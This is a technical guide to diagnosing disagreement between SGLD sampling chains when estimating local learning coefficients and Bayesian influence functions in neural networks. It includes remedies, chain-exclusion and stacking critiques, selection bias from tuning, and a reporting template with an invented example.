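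Hitchcock and Hoogland then compared RMSPropSGLD with plain SGLD on a transformer with four attention layers, using four step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.003. They estimated the LLC of an attention head throughout training, and the RMSPropSGLD curves were more consistent across step sizes. When its steps became too large, RMSPropSGLD returned NaN, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values without a clear warning. Several SGLD chains with the same unsuitable step size could therefore all return similar wrong values.

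Nobody knows the true LLC of the head, so the evidence that the estimates are inaccurate is that they changed with the step size. Comparing estimates across step sizes is a useful check, but it would not reveal an error caused by the tether. Checking estimates against the upper limit on the LLC cannot replace this comparison, because the limit is about 16,000 for a head with about 33,000 weights, and a badly wrong estimate can easily be lower than that.

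### Testing covariances by retraining

No one has an equivalent set of networks with known BIFs, but researchers can test a BIF's predictions by retraining. Kreer and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 with about two million parameters on CIFAR-10 and computed the BIF of its training images on 10,000 test images. They then retrained the network from scratch on each of 100 random subsets of the training images. To predict the loss on a test image after each retraining, they added up the scores of the images in that subset. The linear datamodelling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses.

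Kreer and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds. The BIF, EK-FAC and GradSim (the dot product of two examples' gradients) gave similar scores within each seed, but the scores varied substantially across seeds. They conclude that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions in general do not capture the effect of individual training examples.

SGLD cannot be the main cause of this variation, because EK-FAC and GradSim use no chains and their scores varied too. The trained network, the subsets and the retraining all changed with the seed. To measure how much sampling contributes, one would keep the network and the retrained models fixed and rerun only the chains.

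Agreement between the BIF and EK-FAC is stronger evidence than agreement between chains because the two methods make different numerical errors, but it still leaves some errors undetected. The LDS uses ranks, so a step-size error that doubled every covariance would not change it. The original network also trained for eight epochs and the retrained ones for one, a mismatch that affects every method.

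The score is open to question because, as Kreer and colleagues print the formula, it partly depends on how hard the test images are. The formula ranks the test images within each retrained model and then averages over models, so an image that is hard for every model ranks high whatever the training subset. The more usual version ranks the models separately for each test image.

#### A lower score on a language model

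Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of Pythia-14M on random halves of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences and predicted the losses on 256 other sequences.

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| GradSim | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

If the standard deviations describe the spread over the 100 fine-tuned models, the standard errors are about 0.01 and the gap is too large to be due to chance. The 0.110 is also the best result from a wide search over sampler settings, so a typical setting did worse.

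Kreer and colleagues blame the gap on poor sampling, which is plausible. At their settings, plain SGLD would give each correlation between losses a standard error of at least about 0.13. Random error in the predictions lowers the LDS, and it would have to make up three-quarters of the predictions' variance to reduce the LDS from 0.221 to 0.110. With four chains, predictions made from two single chains would then have a correlation of only about 0.08. One could check this correlation from the saved losses, and a much higher value would rule out random error as the full explanation and point to a problem that all the chains share.

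The chains may all leave out weights that matter. In their language-model experiments, Kreer and colleagues usually sampled only the attention weights, but the fine-tuning changed every weight. If this experiment followed the same rule, its BIF left out any influence that acts through the other layers, and better chains would not recover it.

Computing GradSim on the attention weights alone could help to separate these explanations, and it requires no chains. When the local posterior is roughly Gaussian, the main part of the BIF divides each direction's contribution by nβμ + γ, where μ is the curvature in that direction. In this experiment nβ was 800 and the tether strength γ was 50,000, so the tether dominates wherever the curvature is well below 62. If most directions are like this, the main part of the BIF is nearly proportional to GradSim on the same weights, and a well-sampled BIF should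 get a similar score. A GradSim score near 0.11 would suggest that the restriction to attention weights caused most of the gap. A score near 0.2 would suggest that the cause was the sampling, or effects of the loss landscape that gradients do not capture.

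## What to do when chains disagree, and what to report

When chains disagree, it is best to find the cause before changing any settings, because some changes hide the disagreement without fixing the underlying problem. For example, a stronger tether makes almost any set of chains agree, whether they were unstable, had not run long enough or were in different valleys. Plotting every chain's raw losses from the first step usually narrows down the cause.

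### Matching the remedy to the pattern

| What the traces show | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| One chain climbs without limit or ends in NaN | Steps too large | Smaller steps in every chain |
| Rare spikes, after which the chain recovers | Steps nearly too large, or a hard minibatch | Measure the loss at the spike again on fixed data |
| All chains rise slowly together | Burn-in too short | Longer chains and a longer burn-in |
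| A chain drops below the loss at w* | w* is not a minimum, or the chain has escaped | More training, or a stronger tether |
| Flat traces at different levels | Separate regions, or different evaluation data | Common evaluation data, then longer chains |

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) illustrates three of these failures with plots of the running LLC estimate for each chain. This running average lags behind the raw losses, which show immediately when a chain levels off. If the loss climbs steadily for 500 steps and then levels off, the running estimate has reached only 75% of its final value after 1,000 steps and 88% after 2,000.

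If one chain diverges, all the chains need smaller steps, because the surviving chains used the same step size and their estimates may already be inflated. Covering the same distance then takes more steps. *Patterning* cut the step size about threefold, to 0.0003, and took about three times as many draws, which it describes as sampling the same process at a higher time resolution. For models that check whether brackets balance, it found larger steps unstable and used a step size of 0.000003 with 5,000 draws per chain. With plain SGLD and the paper's γ of 500, the autocorrelation time in a flat direction would be about 2,700 steps. If every step supplied a draw, the 20,000 draws from the four chains were worth fewer than eight independent draws in that direction.

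When all the chains drift upward, discarding more of the early draws helps only if the traces level off before the end. Otherwise the chains have to run longer.

Flat traces at different levels are the hardest case. If the gap remains when the chains are evaluated on the same data, one can take the final weights of the outlying chain and of a typical one, and start several new chains from each with fresh noise. The tether must stay centred on the original w*, or the new chains will sample a different distribution. If both groups reach the same level, the original chains were too short. If they stay apart, no merging rule can recover how much probability each region holds, so the report should give a separate estimate for each region.

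In very small networks, one can identify the regions directly. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies a network that compresses six features into two dimensions and whose main solutions are polygons. The researchers coloured each draw by its polygon and checked that all the chains visited the same types of solution.

### Remedies that change the quantity

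Smaller steps, longer chains, a longer burn-in and larger minibatches leave the target local posterior unchanged, whereas changing γ or nβ changes it. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that the LLC estimate for a single trained model changed log-linearly with γ at each of several step sizes, and concludes that comparisons require constant settings. If one checkpoint needs a larger γ, every checkpoint in the comparison therefore needs the same γ.

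Changes to nβ can be very large. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* recommends setting it to m/log m, where m is the minibatch size, instead of n/log n. With minibatches of 100, this is about 22, compared with 72,000 for a dataset of a million examples. The lower value is more practical because a high nβ requires smaller steps and therefore longer chains. But it also makes the distribution broader, so the chains no longer sample from the original one.

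The way a program defines its settings can hide such a change. The same guide sweeps over ε and the two products

β̃ = ε · nβ/2 and γ̃ = ε · γ/2

Halving ε while holding β̃ and γ̃ fixed doubles both nβ and γ. It does not change the size of the gradient part of each step, so a quadratic direction that was unstable remains unstable. Reducing the step size without changing the local posterior requires halving ε, β̃ and γ̃ together.

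Strengthening the tether to stop escapes is reasonable if the question concerns only the valley around w*, but it does not improve sampling across several regions. In *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020) make a similar objection about topic models, which sort words into themes. Some researchers tune those models until the competing solutions disappear, but doing so changes the model.

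### A published selection procedure

Hitchcock and colleagues describe how they chose settings for their two physical systems:

1. Sweep the step size, nβ and γ on logarithmic scales, at several training checkpoints.
2. Reject a setting if the loss traces have large spikes, do not level off or are significantly autocorrelated, or if the chains level off at different values.
3. If no setting passes, try more values, run longer chains or use larger minibatches.
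4. Once a single setting passes at all the selected checkpoints, run it at every checkpoint and inspect the traces from those runs too.
5. Report the mean over chains, with a standard error from the spread between them.

The fourth step matters because a setting that works at the end of training can make chains diverge at earlier checkpoints. Choosing settings by their loss traces rather than by the susceptibilities also kept the researchers from simply picking the setting that gave the most attractive result.

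However, Hitchcock and colleagues' criteria are visual and have no numerical thresholds, so another group could choose different values of nβ and γ and measure a different quantity. Rejecting every setting at which chains level off at different values also favours settings that confine the chains, even when the local posterior has several regions.

Hitchcock and colleagues did not systematically study how their susceptibilities depend on the settings, and they left the robustness of the selection procedure to future work. As support, they cite their successful predictions, such as the finding that models learn percolation faster from sparser grids. These successes are good evidence for the direction of the effect but little evidence for its size. Repeating the analysis at two or three other settings that passed would be a partial check.

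Comparing samplers is a useful check, but it only tests whether the result depends on the sampler. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* compares two samplers at four values of γ from 0 to 10. At each value, the two samplers' matrices had a similarity of at least 0.988, where 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that the choice of sampler mattered little at each γ, but it doesn't show that the result is the same across all four. The comparison also used a single small automaton and set another parameter, α, to a hundred times its value in the main runs.

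### When to exclude a chain

Excluding a chain is easiest to defend when its computation has failed, as with NaN losses, and the researcher wrote down the exclusion rule before seeing the estimates. Even then, the other chains may be unreliable too. In Lau and colleagues' experiments on deep linear networks, some runs failed because chains diverged. Some of the remaining runs had unusually low acceptance probabilities, which suggests milder instability that a rule about NaN would miss.

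*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* gives a rule for removing chains that escape the starting solution. The researchers ran ten chains from each solution and discarded any chain with more than 5% of its draws below the starting loss. For the six-sided solution, the remaining chains gave an LLC of 9.03 with a standard deviation of 0.59, close to the exact value of 8.5.

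The rule suits this purpose because the researchers wanted the LLC of one particular solution, and a chain that has left that solution no longer describes it. But the rule can miss a late escape. If a chain gives an LLC of 30 for the first 95% of its draws and −50 for the rest, it passes with an estimate of 26. The rule also requires accurate losses. With an LLC of 40, an nβ of 2,000 and a measurement error of 0.125 per draw, about 44% of a healthy chain's draws would appear to lie below the starting loss, and the rule would discard the chain.

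The researchers also chose step sizes by hand, ranging from 0.0000005 to 0.00005, so that most chains would pass. If nβ followed Lau and colleagues' default, a direction with a curvature of 0.1 would reach only a quarter of its final variance after 10,000 of the smallest steps, but practically all of it after 10,000 of the largest. The lowest LLC estimates came from runs with the smallest steps, so some of the differences between solutions may come from the step size.

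A chain that disagrees with the others can also be the only one that has found the right region. The same study ran six chains on the full posterior for a dataset of 4,000 examples. Most started near a five-sided solution and rarely left it, and only one of those reached the six-sided solution, which has a lower loss. The six-sided solution already dominated the posterior at 1,000 examples, and a lower loss counts for more as the dataset grows. Discarding that chain would have removed some of the best evidence about where the probability lies.

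Restarting a chain that looks bad is also a way of excluding it. Yao, Vehtari and Gelman point out that it is hard to tell a poor starting point from an undesirable region, and that a restart may leave part of the distribution unexplored. The report should therefore count restarts as exclusions and give the result with and without the excluded chain if that chain returned finite values.

### Weighting chains by their predictions

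Stacking is an alternative to both exclusion and equal weighting. Yao, Vehtari and Gelman start chains in many places, check that each has settled by comparing its two halves, and then look for the mixture of chains that predicts best. The chain weights v_c are non-negative, add up to 1 and maximise

Σ_i log( Σ_c v_c · p_c(yᵢ) )

where p_c(yᵢ) is the average probability that chain c's draws give to example i when that example is left out of the fit. Reweighting the existing draws approximates the effect of leaving the example out, so there is no need to run the chains again. Unlike pooling, stacking does not give a region more influence because more chains happened to land there.

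The chain weights are not the posterior probabilities of the regions. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, half the data scatter around 10 and half around −10, but the model allows only one centre. With 100 data points, the posterior puts almost all its probability on a centre near 10, while stacking gives that region a weight of 0.52. The stacked mixture predicts new data much better because it covers both groups, but it gives the centre a variance of about 96, compared with roughly 0.04 under the posterior. Stacking can distort a BIF or a susceptibility in the same way.

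A more direct objection to stacking for the LLC is that it gives more weight to chains with low losses. With estimates of 41, 43, 42 and 90 and an nβ of 30, the fourth chain's average loss is 1.6 higher than that of the others. Stacking would probably give it almost no weight, even if it had sampled a real part of the local posterior.

Chains that stay near the same w* may also predict almost equally well, in which case the data hardly determine the weights. *HyperMC* (2026), which tunes samplers automatically, reports a related result for logistic regression, where most sampler configurations had nearly the same predictive accuracy even when their draws matched the posterior to very different degrees. Predictive accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which chain has the right covariances. Stacking makes sense for predicting with several networks, but not for correcting a BIF or an LLC.

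### Tuning until the chains agree

Agreement is weaker evidence when the researcher has searched for it. Cowles, Roberts and Rosenthal (1997), in *Possible biases induced by MCMC convergence diagnostics*, analyse a simple case. Suppose a researcher repeats a pair of independent runs until their means nearly agree, then reports the common value. If each mean has probability density f(x), the chance that both fall near x is proportional to f(x)², and so is the density of the reported value. With k runs, that density is proportional to f(x)ᵏ.

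For a normal distribution, squaring the density halves the variance, but averaging two runs without any selection does the same, so selection adds no precision. It also makes the error bar too small, because the spread between the selected runs is close to zero whatever the true uncertainty. If the distribution is skewed, selection also biases the reported value, though this bias is small for the LLC. In the quadratic case, with four chains of ten effective draws each, it is less than 0.1.

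In an ordinary sweep, the error bar can be much too small at the setting where the chains agree best. Suppose a sweep has twenty equally good settings, with four chains at each and a true standard deviation of 4 between chains. The standard error of each mean is 2. But at the setting where the chains agree best, the observed standard deviation is typically about 1.2, which gives a standard error of 0.6. The nominal 95% interval at that setting contains the true mean only about two-thirds of the time.

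Choosing the burn-in from the same draws causes a similar problem. Cowles and colleagues started 300 chains in the target distribution, so none needed a burn-in. They then applied four versions of the Geweke diagnostic and discarded early draws whenever a chain failed. Each version shortened between 41 and 49 of the chains. In those chains, the mean squared error for one of the two parameters was 33% to 125% higher than with the full runs.

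Their remedy is to choose the burn-in on pilot chains and then compute the estimate from a fresh run. The same approach works for the sampler settings and the exclusion rule. One fixes all of these after the pilot, runs new chains with different random seeds, and reports their results, including any disagreement. This takes extra computation, but the pilot can use fewer chains or cover only some checkpoints.

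Carroll and colleagues came close to this by tuning on shorter chains at a few checkpoints. They looked for a range of step sizes over which the LLC estimate stayed constant, which is a better criterion than agreement between chains. They then used one compromise setting for every model to keep the comparison fair.

Even an automatic criterion has to suit the quantity of interest. *HyperMC* minimises a measure of the mismatch between the draws and the posterior, but the setting with the lowest mismatch did not always give the most accurate posterior standard deviations. The setting with the best general score may likewise not be the best one for a BIF.

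A smooth curve over training does not show that the individual estimates are accurate. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* used the same random seed and minibatches at every checkpoint to keep the noise the same. This smooths the curve because neighbouring checkpoints share much of their sampling error, but it does not make any single estimate more accurate. The paper also repeated the estimates with varying seeds, which is the right check, and found the same overall shape.

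Shared seeds also complicate the error bar on the difference between two LLCs. If each LLC has a standard error of 2, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 when the runs are independent, 0.9 when their errors have a correlation of 0.9, and 4 in the worst case, a correlation of −1. Ji and colleagues, whose runs share seeds, report upper bounds that hold for any correlation. A less cautious option is to match the chains by seed, compute the difference for each pair, and estimate the standard error from the spread of those differences.

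### What to report

Readers need enough detail to repeat the merging and to see whether a different way of combining the chains would change the result. The table lists what to include, with example entries for an invented BIF experiment with five chains.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Covariance between the losses on training example A and query B |
| Local posterior | nβ = 30, γ = 300, all weights free |
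| Sampler | SGLD from w*, step size 0.0001, minibatches of 256, separate noise and minibatches for each chain |
| Length | 500 burn-in steps, then 2,000 draws, one per step |
| Choice of settings | Pilot chains with other seeds; everything fixed before the final run |
| Exclusions | Chain 5, NaN at step 640; the rule was to drop any chain with a non-finite loss |
| Merging rule | Average of the per-chain covariances |
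| Result | 0.022, standard error 0.0022, 95% interval 0.015 to 0.029; the BIF is −0.022 |
| Within-chain part | 0.0220 |
| Between-chain part | 0.0006 |
| R-hat | 1.004 for the product of deviations; 1.008 for loss A and 1.012 for loss B |
| ESS | 430 for the product; 240 for loss A and 160 for loss B |
| Half the step size, twice the steps | 0.021, standard error 0.0024, no failed chains |
| γ = 100 | 0.035, standard error 0.0050 |

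The values for each chain go beside it:

| Chain | Mean loss on A | Mean loss on B | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 3.02 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 3.05 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 2.08 | 2.99 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 2.12 | 3.06 | 0.024 |
| 5 | NaN | NaN | NaN |

For a full matrix, the equivalent is a file containing each chain's covariance matrix and mean vector, from which anyone can recompute both parts.

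An error bar can show the spread across single chains or the uncertainty in their average, and a label saying which prevents a common misunderstanding. In the regression experiments of *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, the error bars are standard deviations over ten chains. Repeating the whole ten-chain estimate with new seeds gave a standard deviation of only 4.2 on average, which corresponds to about 13 for single chains if the chains are independent.

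In the invented example, the R-hat for loss B is just above the threshold of 1.01, and two of the three ESS values are below 400, so longer chains would help. The choice of merging rule hardly matters, because pooling would give 0.0226 instead of 0.0220. The failed chain is more worrying, but the rerun with smaller steps had no failures and gave almost the same covariance, so a large step-size error is unlikely. The value at γ = 100 shows how much the answer depends on the tether.
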